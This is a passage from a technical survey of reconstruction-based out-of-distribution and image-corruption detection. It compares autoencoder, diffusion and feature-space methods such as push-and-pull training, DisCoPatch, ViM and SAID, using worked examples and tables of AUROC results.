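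Blur is harder for a denoising autoencoder because it destroys information. Suppose a clean photograph contains 100 faint one-pixel details, each equally likely to be 0.1 brighter or 0.1 darker than its surroundings. Blur removes them all, so the blurred copy is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1 away from the clean photograph. Nothing in the copy shows which details were bright. If the network fills them in at random, about half are wrong by 0.2, and the output is √(50 × 0.2²) = 1.41 away from the clean photograph. Returning the blurred copy unchanged gives a smaller error, so training favours it, and the detector's score for the blurred photograph is then 0.

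Real blur usually leaves some information about the lost detail, so a good network can restore part of it. Where the network cannot, the output that minimizes the denoising loss stays close to the blurred input.

### Memory modules

An earlier method, from *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019), restricts what the decoder receives. The detector learns a fixed number of typical codes from clean data, compares each new image's code with them, and decodes a weighted average of the few most similar. A network trained on images of the digit 5 therefore reconstructs a 9 as a 5. When each class in turn was treated as normal, the average AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10.

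The engineer has to choose the size of the memory. Gong and colleagues used 100 codes for MNIST, 500 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for video, and their results on one video dataset were stable once the memory was large enough. They report that the memory adds 0.0004 seconds per frame, but their timings, 0.0262 seconds with the memory and 0.0266 without, show no slowdown. Lost detail may be a more serious problem for corruption detection. A few stored codes cannot describe every texture in a clean photograph, and whatever they omit raises the clean image's score.

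### The push-and-pull loss

Yamaç and colleagues keep the denoising loss and add a penalty for outputs that stay too close to the damaged copy. Let y = D(E(x̃)) be the output for a damaged copy, and let d(a, b) be the distance between two images. The loss for one pair of clean and damaged images is

L = d(y, x) + max(0, α · d(x̃, x) − d(y, x̃))

The term d(y, x) is the *pull*, which is smallest when the output equals the clean image. The rest is the *push*. It contains three quantities:

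- d(x̃, x) is the size of the damage.
- α · d(x̃, x) is the margin, the distance that the output should keep from the damaged copy. The engineer chooses α.
- d(y, x̃) is the distance that the output actually keeps. If it is smaller than the margin, the shortfall adds to the loss. Otherwise the push is 0.

The margin grows with the damage, so the network has to change a badly blurred photograph more than a slightly blurred one. Setting α = 0 removes this requirement and leaves a denoising autoencoder.

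The training loss also includes the ordinary reconstruction error on undamaged images, which discourages the network from altering every input. An optional sparsity penalty favours codes with few active values.

For the blurred photograph with 100 missing details, the loss L takes these values:

| Output | Distance from clean image | Distance from blurred copy | Loss, α = 0 | Loss, α = 1 | Loss, α = 2 |
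|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred copy, unchanged | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Details filled in at random | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Clean image | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The clean image always has the lowest loss, but the network cannot recover it from the blurred copy. Of the other two outputs, the unchanged copy has the lower loss under denoising alone. With α = 1, the output with restored details has the lower loss instead, and the detector's score rises from 0 to 1. Half of the restored details are wrong, but detection only requires the output to differ from the input.

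If the push is 0 for a damaged copy, that copy's score is at least α times the size of its damage. This guarantee covers only the damaged copies used in training. The network may still reproduce images with other kinds of damage.

With α = 2, even a perfect repair has a positive loss, because the clean image is closer to the damaged copy than the margin requires. Larger values still worked better in tests with one normal class at a time. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.690 for the plain autoencoder, 0.693 with denoising alone, 0.695 with α = 1 and 0.713 with α = 2, and it hardly changed up to α = 6. On MNIST, by contrast, denoising alone accounted for most of the gain, raising the AUROC from 0.947 to 0.985, and the push brought it to 0.994. Yamaç and colleagues chose α and when to stop training using a validation set that included anomalies, which a user with only clean images could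 not do.

### A second autoencoder inside the first

Even after this training, the first autoencoder may rebuild some images it should reject. Yamaç and colleagues therefore add a second autoencoder that works on the codes of the first:

1. They train the first autoencoder with push and pull, then freeze its weights.
2. They encode the clean training images and use the resulting codes as training data for the second autoencoder.
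3. They disturb these codes, for example with noise, and train the second autoencoder with the same push-and-pull loss.
4. For a new image, the detector runs the first encoder, the whole second autoencoder and the first decoder. The score is the distance between the original image and the final output.

The second autoencoder can be narrower or wider than the codes it receives. On CIFAR-10 it compresses 64 values to 32. In the MNIST experiments below it expands nine values to 60, which avoids discarding features that belong to only one of the clean classes. A network this wide can copy its input, so it must also be trained to reject damaged copies. When it was trained on ordinary reconstruction alone, it left the AUROC unchanged at 0.893.

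The table shows how each change affected detection when the digits 4, 5 and 7 were normal and the other seven were anomalies. Each row from the fifth onwards adds to the one above it, and every AUROC uses only the pixel distance between input and output.

| Network and training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reproduced baseline, two latent values | 0.866 |
| Nine latent values | 0.893 |
| Nine latent values, denoising | 0.895 |
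| Nine latent values, push and pull instead of denoising | 0.897 |
| Second autoencoder | 0.909 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
| Hiding parts of the training images (full method) | 0.929 |

The wider bottleneck alone provided 0.027 of the total gain of 0.063. Push and pull added only 0.004 to the single autoencoder, which is no more than the typical variation between training runs. It helped more when there was a second autoencoder to train. The sparsity penalty helped here, but with seven normal digits and no hidden image parts, it lowered the AUROC of the two-stage detector from 0.816 to 0.782.

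Yamaç and colleagues also measured how much the second autoencoder changed the code, to find out which anomalies each autoencoder exposes. They set thresholds on the image error and on this change so that the two thresholds together flagged about 5% of normal digits.

| Unfamiliar digit | Image error above threshold | Code change above threshold | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
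| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 87.0% |

The first encoder drops most of what distinguishes an 8 and gives it a code close to that of a 5. The image error is therefore large, but the second autoencoder barely changes that code. The first autoencoder rebuilds 1s well, so their codes still represent a 1. The second autoencoder moves these codes towards those of 7s, so the code change reveals 1s that the image error misses. Most 9s pass both tests because they are too close to the normal digits in pixel distance.

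Much of the second autoencoder's benefit seems to come from the digit 1. Without the sparsity penalty or hidden image parts, the second autoencoder raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816 when seven digits were normal and 1 was among the unfamiliar ones, but only from 0.921 to 0.922 when 1 was among five normal digits.

### Results on damaged photographs

Push and pull helped much more with the blurred, rainy and underwater photographs that the plain autoencoder had failed to separate from clean ones. It could not improve the results on noisy photographs, because the plain autoencoder already separated them perfectly.

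| Damage | Plain autoencoder, AUROC | Push and pull, AUROC | With second autoencoder, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| Average of 16 settings | 0.504 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

How far these results show transfer to new damage depends on what the network saw in training. A program made a fresh damaged copy of each clean training crop in four steps:

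1. It applied defocus, motion and Gaussian blur, each at random and sometimes in combination.
2. In half the copies, it shrank the image by a factor of up to two and enlarged it again.
3. It always added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 6 on the 0-to-255 scale.
4. It compressed 80% of the copies as JPEG files with a quality setting between 70 and 95.

The noise test therefore used a type of damage familiar from training, but stronger, with a standard deviation of 25. The blur tests required the detector to generalize more, because their blur came from averaging successive video frames. This smeared moving objects but left the background sharp, whereas the training program mostly blurred whole crops evenly. On the REDS frames, the two-stage detector's AUROC rose from 0.600 at the mildest blur to 0.781, 0.955, 0.997 and 1.000 as the blur grew stronger. The plain autoencoder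 did better at the mildest level, with 0.727.

With push and pull, the single autoencoder reconstructed blurred images less accurately than sharp ones, as intended. Its reconstruction quality fell from 43.42 dB on sharp REDS frames to 30.51 dB on the most blurred ones, so the squared error grew about twentyfold. It was also less accurate on clean images than the plain autoencoder, which reached 63.04 dB on the same sharp frames. However, 43.42 dB still corresponds to an error of less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

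The best apparent evidence of transfer comes from rain and underwater haze, which were absent from training, but these results may reflect a difference in fine detail. The clean pictures in these tests, the DIV8K crops, generally contain more fine detail per pixel than the rainy and underwater ones. A network trained to react to blur, shrinking and compression might respond to that difference even without any rain or water.

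A threshold set on DIV8K crops might flag many sharp GoPro frames. The push-and-pull autoencoder rebuilt DIV8K crops at about 44 dB but sharp GoPro frames at only 33.80 dB, which is worse than its 37.08 dB average on the heavy-rain collection. Undamaged pictures from one source can therefore have larger errors than rainy pictures from another. The underwater collection includes a cleaner reference version of each picture, but Yamaç and colleagues used these references only to sort the pictures by severity.

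The comparison also lacks two useful controls. A denoising autoencoder trained on the same damaged copies would show how much training the detector to reject those copies contributes on photographs. A classifier trained to tell the clean crops from their damaged copies would show whether reconstruction is needed.

### DisCoPatch

Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoPatch*, train a classifier of this general kind, but a VAE supplies the negative examples. The method trains two networks together on 64 × 64 pixel patches cropped at random from clean images:

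1. The VAE encodes and rebuilds each patch. Its reconstructions usually lack fine detail, much like blurred photographs.
2. The VAE's decoder also turns random codes into new patches. Generated images often have abnormal fine detail, sometimes too much of it.
3. A *discriminator*, a network with a single output between 0 and 1, learns to give real patches high values and both kinds of artificial patch low values.
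4. The VAE learns to raise the discriminator's output for its artificial patches while keeping its reconstructions accurate.

As the artificial patches become more realistic, the discriminator has to separate real patches from closer imitations. After training, the detector uses only the discriminator. The detector crops 64 patches from a new image, averages the discriminator's outputs for them and flags the image if the average is low. The discriminator has 6.2 million parameters and takes about 1.6 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

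DisCoPatch's discriminator uses *batch normalization*, which subtracts each feature's mean over a group of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. At test time, most networks use averages of these statistics stored during training. DisCoPatch instead calculates them from the patches of the image being tested.

Caetano and colleagues showed the effect of this choice by testing a whole-image version on new classes that resemble the training classes. The AUROC was 0.384 with stored statistics, 0.649 with statistics from each test image alone, and 1.000 with statistics from groups of 256 test images. The perfect score is not realistic, because every group was either entirely in-distribution or entirely OOD, so each image's score drew on 255 others of the same kind. Using patches from a single image avoids this problem. On the same task, the patch version reached 0.903 with four patches,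 0.951 with 64 and 0.953 with 512. Normalizing each patch separately lowered the AUROC with 64 patches to 0.928 or 0.850, depending on the method.

It is less clear why the statistics help. Suppose four patches have the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a feature that measures edge strength. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Halving the image's contrast halves the four original values but leaves the normalized values unchanged. An even loss of contrast should therefore be almost undetectable after the first layer.

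The discriminator nevertheless detected the contrast corruption in ImageNet-C well. It may have responded to side effects, such as the loss of faint detail through rounding and compression at low contrast. Caetano and colleagues describe the network's reliance on group statistics as a learned shortcut and leave a layer-by-layer analysis to future work.

DisCoPatch is not reconstruction-based by the definition used here, because in use it neither rebuilds images nor measures reconstruction error. Its VAE supplies damaged copies for training, as the program that blurs and compresses training crops does for push and pull. The push-and-pull detector scores an image by its distance from its rebuilt version, so it does meet the definition.

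A VAE reconstructs blurred photographs so well that a detector based on its reconstruction error can miss them. In DisCoPatch, the same tendency to smooth images gives the discriminator blurry negative examples, so it learns to reject blur. But detection then depends on the damage looking more like the VAE's mistakes than like real patches. On ImageNet-C, DisCoPatch was worst at detecting JPEG compression, possibly because ImageNet's photographs are themselves JPEG files, so the patches it learned to accept also contain traces of compression.

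## Reconstructing the classifier's internal features

Push-and-pull training and DisCoPatch both start from pixels, so their networks must learn in detail what undamaged grass, skin and sky look like. A trained classifier reduces each photograph to a much shorter list of numbers, called features, that help determine its label. In the early 2020s, several research groups began measuring reconstruction error on these features instead of on pixels.

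The autoencoder usually reconstructs the feature vector v that the classifier's second-to-last layer outputs. The last layer multiplies v by a weight matrix and adds a constant for each class, which gives the *logits*, the inputs to softmax.

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that pixels are a poor reconstruction target because the decoder has to recover many details that are irrelevant to whether an image is unfamiliar. Storing those details takes a large latent space, which makes it easier for the network to rebuild unfamiliar images too. The classifier's features leave out most of this detail, so a smaller latent space is enough. Feature vectors also have the same length for images of any size, and an engineer can train the detector on stored vectors without access to the images, which may be private.

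Leaving out detail can also hide corruption. If a classifier is so insensitive to grain that it gives the sharp and grainy dog images the same v, no detector that uses only v can tell them apart.

### Reconstruction error and data certainty

Zhou models the probability that an image is in-distribution as a product:

P(x is in-distribution) = P(E(x) lies among the clean codes) × F(error)

F is a decreasing function that converts the reconstruction error into a probability. If the code lies among those of clean images, a good decoder returns something like a clean image, and the error measures how far the input is from it. But the error may be low even for an unfamiliar input if its code lies elsewhere. Zhou gives the example of an all-black image passed through an autoencoder without constant terms. The code is zero, the output is black, and the error is 0, so only the first factor can identify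 the image as unfamiliar.

The equation gives a reason to combine reconstruction error with a latent score, as Denouden and colleagues had done by adding the two. But Zhou does not prove the assumption behind the second factor, that when the code lies among the clean ones, the probability depends only on the size of the error.

The first factor requires knowing where the clean codes lie, so Zhou uses an encoder that forces them into a small, known region. The encoder is one linear layer W followed by softmax, trained with the ordinary classification loss. It assigns nearly all the probability for a clean image to one class, so a code without a dominant class probably lies outside the clean region.

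A code this restricted makes it hard to recover v in one step. Zhou splits the task between two decoders, each of which recovers what one layer of the encoder has lost. D₁ rebuilds v from the logits Wv, and D₂ rebuilds the logits from the probabilities. With e₁ and e₂ as the two errors, the final score is

certainty = Φ(highest probability) × Ψ(e₁) × Ψ(e₂)

Φ is the share of clean images whose highest probability is lower than the given image's, and Ψ is the share whose error is larger. Zhou estimates both from bell curves fitted to 2,000 held-out clean images. If an image's highest probability is above that of 60% of clean images, its first error is smaller than that of 50%, and its second error is smaller than that of 40%, its certainty is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. The detector flags images with low certainty.

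Softmax discards only the overall level of the logits. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With a good decoder, the second error, e₂, therefore measures whether that level is normal for an image with those probabilities.

### The size of the feature vector

Classifiers tend to produce smaller activations for unfamiliar images, which causes a problem for plain reconstruction error. For any one input, a ReLU autoencoder acts as a linear map Γ plus a constant B, so

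||v − v̂|| ≤ ||I − Γ|| · ||v|| + ||B||

The upper limit on the error grows with the length of v. This does not prove that every short vector has a small error, but it means that long vectors have room for much larger ones. Zhou's correction is to divide the error by the length of the original vector:

e = ||v − v̂|| / ||v||

Suppose a clean image has the features (6, 8), of length 10, and the decoder returns (6, 7). An unfamiliar image has the features (0.6, 0.8), of length 1, and the decoder returns (0.6, 0.3). The plain errors are 1 and 0.5, so the unfamiliar image looks more normal. Dividing each error by the length of the original features gives 0.1 and 0.5, so the unfamiliar image correctly gets the higher score.

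Zhou tested each change in turn, starting from an existing pixel autoencoder that restricts its latent space with a density model. The classifier was a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The figures below are averages over five OOD sets of cropped or shrunken photographs.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, plain error | 0.863 | 0.459 |
| Features, plain error | 0.574 | 0.821 |
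| Features, error divided by length | 0.965 | 0.154 |
| Classification loss in place of the density model | 0.972 | 0.130 |
| Two decoders (full method) | 0.986 | 0.053 |

Detection was much worse with features than with pixels until Zhou divided the reconstruction error by the length of the feature vector. On cropped pictures from the scene collection LSUN, the undivided error had an AUROC of 0.075. Reversing the score would have given 0.925, so feature length alone may be a strong signal there. Dividing by the length does not remove this signal, because a very short vector still has an error of about ||B||, which becomes large after division. Zhou did not test length by itself as a detector, so it is uncertain how much the reconstruction contributes.

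The cropped sets may also be unusually easy because their images have a black border. Researchers who later used the same files removed the border first, but Zhou does not mention doing so.

The paper's headline result, an FPR95 of 0.002 on cropped TinyImageNet pictures, should be set aside because it is incompatible with the AUROC of 0.913 reported for the same version of the full method. A detector that accepts 95% of clean images and only 0.2% of OOD images must rank at least 0.95 × 0.998 = 94.8% of clean-OOD pairs correctly, which means an AUROC of at least 0.948. The mismatch probably arose because many products of small probabilities were rounded to 0, which produced ties. The version in the table avoids this by making the fitted bell curves 11 times as wide, and it reached an AUROC of 0.994 and an FPR95 of 0.015 on the same pictures.

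The method also depends on how confident the classifier is on clean images. To raise that confidence, Zhou trained the classifiers without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. The Wide-ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 78% to 77%, but the accuracy of a second classifier, a DenseNet, fell from 77% to 72%. With the DenseNet, rival methods often detected OOD images better.

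### READ: pixel reconstruction measured in feature space

*READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) uses a pixel autoencoder to rebuild the image x as x̂, passes both through the classifier, and compares their feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x̂). RaPP also compares the hidden activations of an original and its rebuilt version, but takes them from the autoencoder's encoder.

READ adds the distance from the image's features to the nearest class. If μᵢ is the average feature vector of class i, and Σ is the covariance of clean features around their class averages, the two parts are

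d_class(x) = minᵢ (φ(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μᵢ)

d_rec(x) = (φ(x) − φ(x̂))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − φ(x̂))

Both are squared Mahalanobis distances with the same Σ, so they can go into one sum:

s(x) = d_class(x) + λ · d_rec(x)

The weight λ corrects for image complexity. Jiang and colleagues found that reconstruction error in feature space, like pixel error, is often low for simple OOD images. They measure an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. The weight is 0.5 if that size falls within the middle 90% of the clean range, and 1 if the image is unusually simple or unusually complex. Suppose a typical clean image has d_rec = 10 and an unusually simple OOD image has d_rec = 6. After weighting, the values are 5 and 6, so the OOD image now ranks higher.

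The next table shows how much each part contributed for a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over nine OOD sets.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error alone | 0.754 | 0.553 |
| Class distance alone | 0.902 | 0.463 |
| Sum of both | 0.908 | 0.376 |
| With the complexity weight | 0.923 | 0.333 |
| With input perturbation (full method) | 0.934 | 0.285 |

Input perturbation shifts each pixel slightly before scoring, in a direction meant to separate clean and OOD images further. The best of the four earlier methods in the comparison had an average FPR95 of 0.383. Most of READ's AUROC comes from the class distance, and reconstruction mainly lowers FPR95. Jiang and colleagues retrained the classifier for a second version. In that version, AUROC was 0.972 for class distance alone, 0.591 for reconstruction error alone, and 0.975 for their sum.

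READ was weakest on new classes that resemble the training classes. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the OOD set, its AUROC was 0.792, lower than the 0.878 obtained by using the classifier's highest probability as the score.

Jiang and colleagues chose the method's settings using damaged copies of clean images, including speckled and pixelated ones, but they did not report how well READ detects such damage. Blur is likely to be a problem for d_rec, as it is for LPIPS, because an accurate reconstruction of a blurred photograph has nearly the same features as the blurred photograph itself. The class distance would then have to detect the blur on its own, unless the blur made the picture simple enough to change λ.

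### The linear version: what a projection leaves over

A linear autoencoder can also rebuild features, and it needs no training beyond a calculation on clean feature vectors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, used one for classifiers trained on ImageNet. The calculation has four steps:

1. Move the origin of the feature space to the point o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where W and b are the last layer's weights and constants and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. In the new coordinates the logits are Wᵀ(v − o), without a constant.
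2. Stack the shifted features of 200,000 training images as the rows of a matrix X, and find the eigenvectors of XᵀX.
3. Keep the D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the *principal space*. Put the others in a matrix R.
4. For a new image, calculate the length of what the principal space leaves over.

residual(v) = ||RRᵀ(v − o)||

This is the linear reconstruction error ||(I − P)x||, with features in place of pixels and o in place of the average. Suppose the shifted features have three values and clean images vary mainly in the first two. A clean image with shifted features (3, 1, 0.2) has a residual of 0.2, and an unfamiliar image with (3, 1, 1.5) has a residual of 1.5. If the last layer gives the third value almost no weight, both images have nearly the same logits, so a detector based on logits or probabilities cannot separate them.

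The residual ignores which class the image resembles. ViM, short for "virtual-logit matching", adds that information by treating the residual as the logit of an extra class, "none of these". A constant α puts it on the same scale as the others:

α = average highest logit / average residual, over the training images

The ViM score is the softmax probability of the extra class. It ranks images in the same order as

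α · residual(v) − ln Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

where lᵢ is the logit of class i. The second term is close to the highest logit when one logit dominates, and researchers already used it as a detector called the energy score. With α = 2, an image with a residual of 4 and a highest logit of 12 scores about 8 − 12 = −4. An image with a residual of 8 and a highest logit of 9 scores about 16 − 9 = 7.

The logits also help with short vectors, for which Zhou's plain error is misleadingly low. If every shifted feature of the first image shrinks by half, its residual falls from 4 to 2, which makes the image look more normal. But its highest logit also falls, from 12 to 6, so the combined score rises from −4 to about −2 and the image looks more suspicious.

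The table gives AUROC values for BiT, a large convolutional classifier, with D = 1,000.

| OOD images | Average residual | Residual alone | Energy alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 4.65 | 0.768 | 0.845 | 0.893 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.04 | 0.806 | 0.848 | 0.915 |
| ImageNet-O (chosen to fool detectors) | 5.16 | 0.816 | 0.636 | 0.839 |
| Texture (surfaces and patterns) | 8.16 | 0.977 | 0.811 | 0.989 |

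The residual worked best on surface textures and worst on animal and plant species, which differ more subtly from ImageNet's classes. ViM beat both of its parts, the residual and energy, on every dataset. With a Vision Transformer pretrained on a larger dataset, the average AUROC was 0.929 for the residual, 0.949 for energy and 0.962 for ViM. None of these tests used corrupted images.

ViM needs clean training features to find the principal space. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead derives a subspace from the classifier's own weights, which helps when the training data are private. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) also splits the features according to the last layer's weights, into a part that determines the logits and a part that hardly affects them. The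 part that hardly affects the logits was better than the full features at separating OOD images that differ greatly from the training classes. Zöngür and colleagues attribute this to training, which barely changes that part because doing so would not improve classification. For OOD images close to the training classes, the part that determines the logits was more useful.

### Noise as the bottleneck

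All the autoencoders above have a bottleneck whose size an engineer fixes before training, and the best size varies from one dataset to another. Diffusion models avoid that choice. They learn to restore a signal z₀ after a program has mixed it with random noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t sets the mixture of signal and noise. At an early step with ᾱ_t = 0.99, the signal keeps 99.5% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, the signal keeps 71% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. At the last step, almost no signal remains. More noise hides more of the input, starting with faint detail, and the model has to fill in the missing parts using what it learned in training. The amount of noise therefore acts as the bottleneck, and one trained network can run at any noise level.

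Graham and colleagues applied this to pixels. They reconstructed each image from 100 noise levels and measured the squared error and LPIPS of every reconstruction. They then expressed each measurement in standard deviations from its average on clean images and took the mean. Their average AUROC over 15 pairs of datasets was 0.795, compared with 0.607 for Denouden's hybrid score.

The error measure mattered as much as the reconstructor. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, LPIPS alone gave an AUROC of 0.985, but squared error alone gave 0.402, so the simple house-number images still tended to have the lower squared error. This fits the proof by Javid and colleagues that even an ideal denoiser can rebuild easy OOD images better than clean ones. For a model trained on house numbers and tested on faces, squared error did better, with 0.997 against 0.875 for LPIPS.

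The 100 reconstructions take 5,050 passes through the network. Using 25 reconstructions instead reduces this to 1,225 passes and lowers the average AUROC by only 0.006, but Graham and colleagues still considered the method better suited to medical scans than to self-driving cars.

In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) hide parts of the image instead of covering all of it with noise. They divide it into an 8 × 8 checkerboard, remove half the squares, and let a diffusion model fill them in. They do this ten times, alternating which half they remove, and the score is the median LPIPS distance between the original and the filled-in versions. With a model trained on portraits, a single attempt per image separated 100 portraits from 100 ImageNet pictures with an AUROC of 0.991. The method should have difficulty with damage that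 covers the whole image, because the remaining squares are damaged too and may lead the model to reproduce the damage.

### Diffusion on features from several layers

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined diffusion with feature reconstruction. Their detector processes an image in five steps:

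1. It passes the image through EfficientNet-b4, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and takes the feature maps from five successive stages. Early stages respond to edges and textures, later ones to parts and objects.
2. It averages each channel of a feature map over all positions in the image. This leaves one number per channel, 720 in total.
3. It normalises the numbers from each stage by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then joins the five lists into one vector z₀.
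4. It adds noise to z₀ according to the formula above.
5. A network of 16 blocks estimates the original vector from the noisy one. The detector mixes this estimate with less noise, runs the network again, and repeats until no noise is left. The result is the rebuilt vector z̃₀.

During training, the network sees only features of clean images and learns to minimize the squared difference between z₀ and its estimate.

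Detection worked best with a small amount of noise, at about steps 3 to 10 of a possible 100. It was poor at step 1 because the network could restore both clean and OOD features, and it declined at later steps because too little of the input remained. Yang and colleagues found this range by testing on OOD images, so users without such images would have to assume that the same range suits their data.

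They compared three scores:

- **Squared error** is the mean squared difference between z₀ and z̃₀.
- **Likelihood regret** is the squared error of the network at the start of training minus its error at the end. Training should improve the reconstruction of clean features much more than that of unfamiliar ones, so a small improvement is suspicious. The name comes from a different VAE score, which measures how much a model's likelihood for one image rises when the model adapts to that image. There, a large improvement is suspicious.
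- **Cosine similarity** compares the direction of the original and rebuilt vectors at each stage. The score is the negative average over the M = 5 stages:

MFsim = −(1/M) Σₘ (fₘ · f̃ₘ) / (||fₘ|| ||f̃ₘ||)

If the original features of a stage are (2, 1) and the rebuilt ones are (4, 2), the mean squared error is 2.5 but the cosine similarity is 1, because only the vector's length has changed. MFsim also gives the early stages more influence than the squared error does. The last stage has 448 of the 720 numbers, so it makes up 62% of the entries in the squared error but only a fifth of MFsim.

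With CIFAR-10 as the clean data, the average AUROC over seven OOD sets, including house numbers, handwritten characters and clothing, was as follows.

| Target | Reconstructor and score | AUROC | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | VAE | 0.906 | 0.7 |
| Pixels | Diffusion (Graham and colleagues) | 0.782 | 11.4 |
| Features | Plain autoencoder, MFsim | 0.812 | 1,224 |
| Features | VAE, MFsim | 0.968 | 1,179 |
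| Features | Diffusion, squared error | 0.988 | 999 |
| Features | Diffusion, likelihood regret | 0.985 | 274 |
| Features | Diffusion, MFsim | 0.997 | 999 |

Diffusion ran almost 90 times as fast on 720 numbers as on pixels. Likelihood regret is slower because it needs reconstructions from two versions of the network.

Diffusion accounts for only part of the improvement, since a VAE on the same features already reached 0.968. The plain autoencoder did much worse, probably because it was the same 16-block network without added noise. That network has no narrow layer, so it could learn to copy its input. EfficientNet learned its features from over a million labelled ImageNet photographs, although Yang and colleagues point out that their method needs no labels. The pixel models learned from the CIFAR-10 images alone, so the comparison favours the feature methods.

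Several of the OOD sets are easy to distinguish from CIFAR-10 by their general appearance, but CIFAR-100 photographs have the same size and style. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the AUROC fell to 0.875 for squared error and 0.856 for MFsim. Both are still far better than the 0.607 of Liu and colleagues' checkerboard method. With CIFAR-100 as the clean set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.705 for squared error and 0.646 for MFsim.

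Likelihood regret was the least reliable of the three scores. With 100 ImageNet classes as the clean data, its average AUROC over four OOD sets was 0.791, and on species photographs it was 0.514, close to chance. Squared error averaged 0.955 and MFsim 0.949.

Yang and colleagues did not test corrupted images, but the design allows some predictions. Noise or blur over the whole image should shift the average of many early channels. A small patch of mud on the lens affects few positions, so it changes the averages only slightly. The detector would miss damage that halves every channel's average, because the normalisation in step 3 restores the original values. Many of the clean images that it wrongly flagged had heavy shadows and little visible content, so it may respond to severe underexposure.

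### Sparse autoencoders and the value of early layers

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., July 2026) examines which layers of a classifier reveal corruption. Its method, SAID, uses *sparse autoencoders*, which limit how many latent values can be active at once instead of using a narrow layer.

For ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, they train one sparse autoencoder on the activations of each of layers 4, 7, 10 and 13. Each encoder computes 2,048 latent values, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to 0. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the k values kept, and training minimizes the squared error. They set k to 128 for layers 4 and 7 and to 384 for layers 10 and 13.

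After training, SAID discards the decoders and does not measure reconstruction error at all. It encodes the clean training images and stores the average code μ of every class at every layer. For a new image, it takes the class ĉ that the classifier predicts and compares the image's code z at each layer l with that class's average:

S(x) = average over l of (z_l · μ_ĉ,l) / (||z_l|| ||μ_ĉ,l||)

SAID flags an image when its score is low. The score depends on which latent values are active together, not on their overall strength. Cosine similarity worked best of the several distance measures tested. Like DisCoPatch, SAID uses reconstruction only to train the detection network.

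Karmacharya and colleagues then scored four OOD sets with one layer at a time. The corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C and a set of close-ups of surface textures were easier to separate at earlier layers than at the last one. The last layer gave the best results for NINCO, which contains new classes, and for ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes as paintings, toys and other renditions.

A two-dimensional plot of the codes shows the same pattern for ImageNet-C. Corrupted photographs largely overlap with clean ones at the last layer, but at layers 4 and 7 they are more clearly separated and cluster by type of corruption. Such plots can distort distances, so the single-layer scores are stronger evidence.

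This is probably because training rewards the classifier for giving a sharp image of a dog and a slightly grainy one the same label. Early layers still represent edges and texture, which grain and blur directly affect, but later layers suppress whatever does not help to name the object. ImageNet-R complicates a simple division between covariate and semantic shift. A painting of a dog also shows a familiar class with a changed appearance, but the change goes beyond local texture and is still visible in the final features.

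Using several layers instead of only the last improved SAID's AUROC on every OOD set. Among the eight methods compared, SAID had the best average on both semantic and covariate shift. Early layers also help without sparse autoencoders. A nearest-neighbour detector gained even more than SAID from using the raw activations of the same layers, although it still performed worse overall. SAID also needs less storage because it keeps only one average code per class and layer.

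These findings expose a weakness in the usual forms of Zhou's detector, READ and ViM, which all rely on features from the end of the classifier. They can respond to damage that changes what the classifier recognizes, but damage that the classifier is robust to leaves little trace in those features, and reconstructing them more accurately cannot recover the lost information. Missing such damage may be harmless if the classifier still gives the right label, but not if the aim is to find a dirty lens before the labels go wrong.

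Adding early layers can also make a detector worse. When Wang and colleagues included lower-level features in a Mahalanobis detector for BiT, its average AUROC on their four OOD sets fell from 0.866 to about 0.56. In the SAID experiments, a related detector that measures Mahalanobis distance relative to typical training data also got worse in some cases. Karmacharya and colleagues chose a plain average over the four layers. Some other weightings did better on one type of shift, but choosing one requires knowing which type to expect or having examples of it.

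## Inferring the clean image behind a corrupted one

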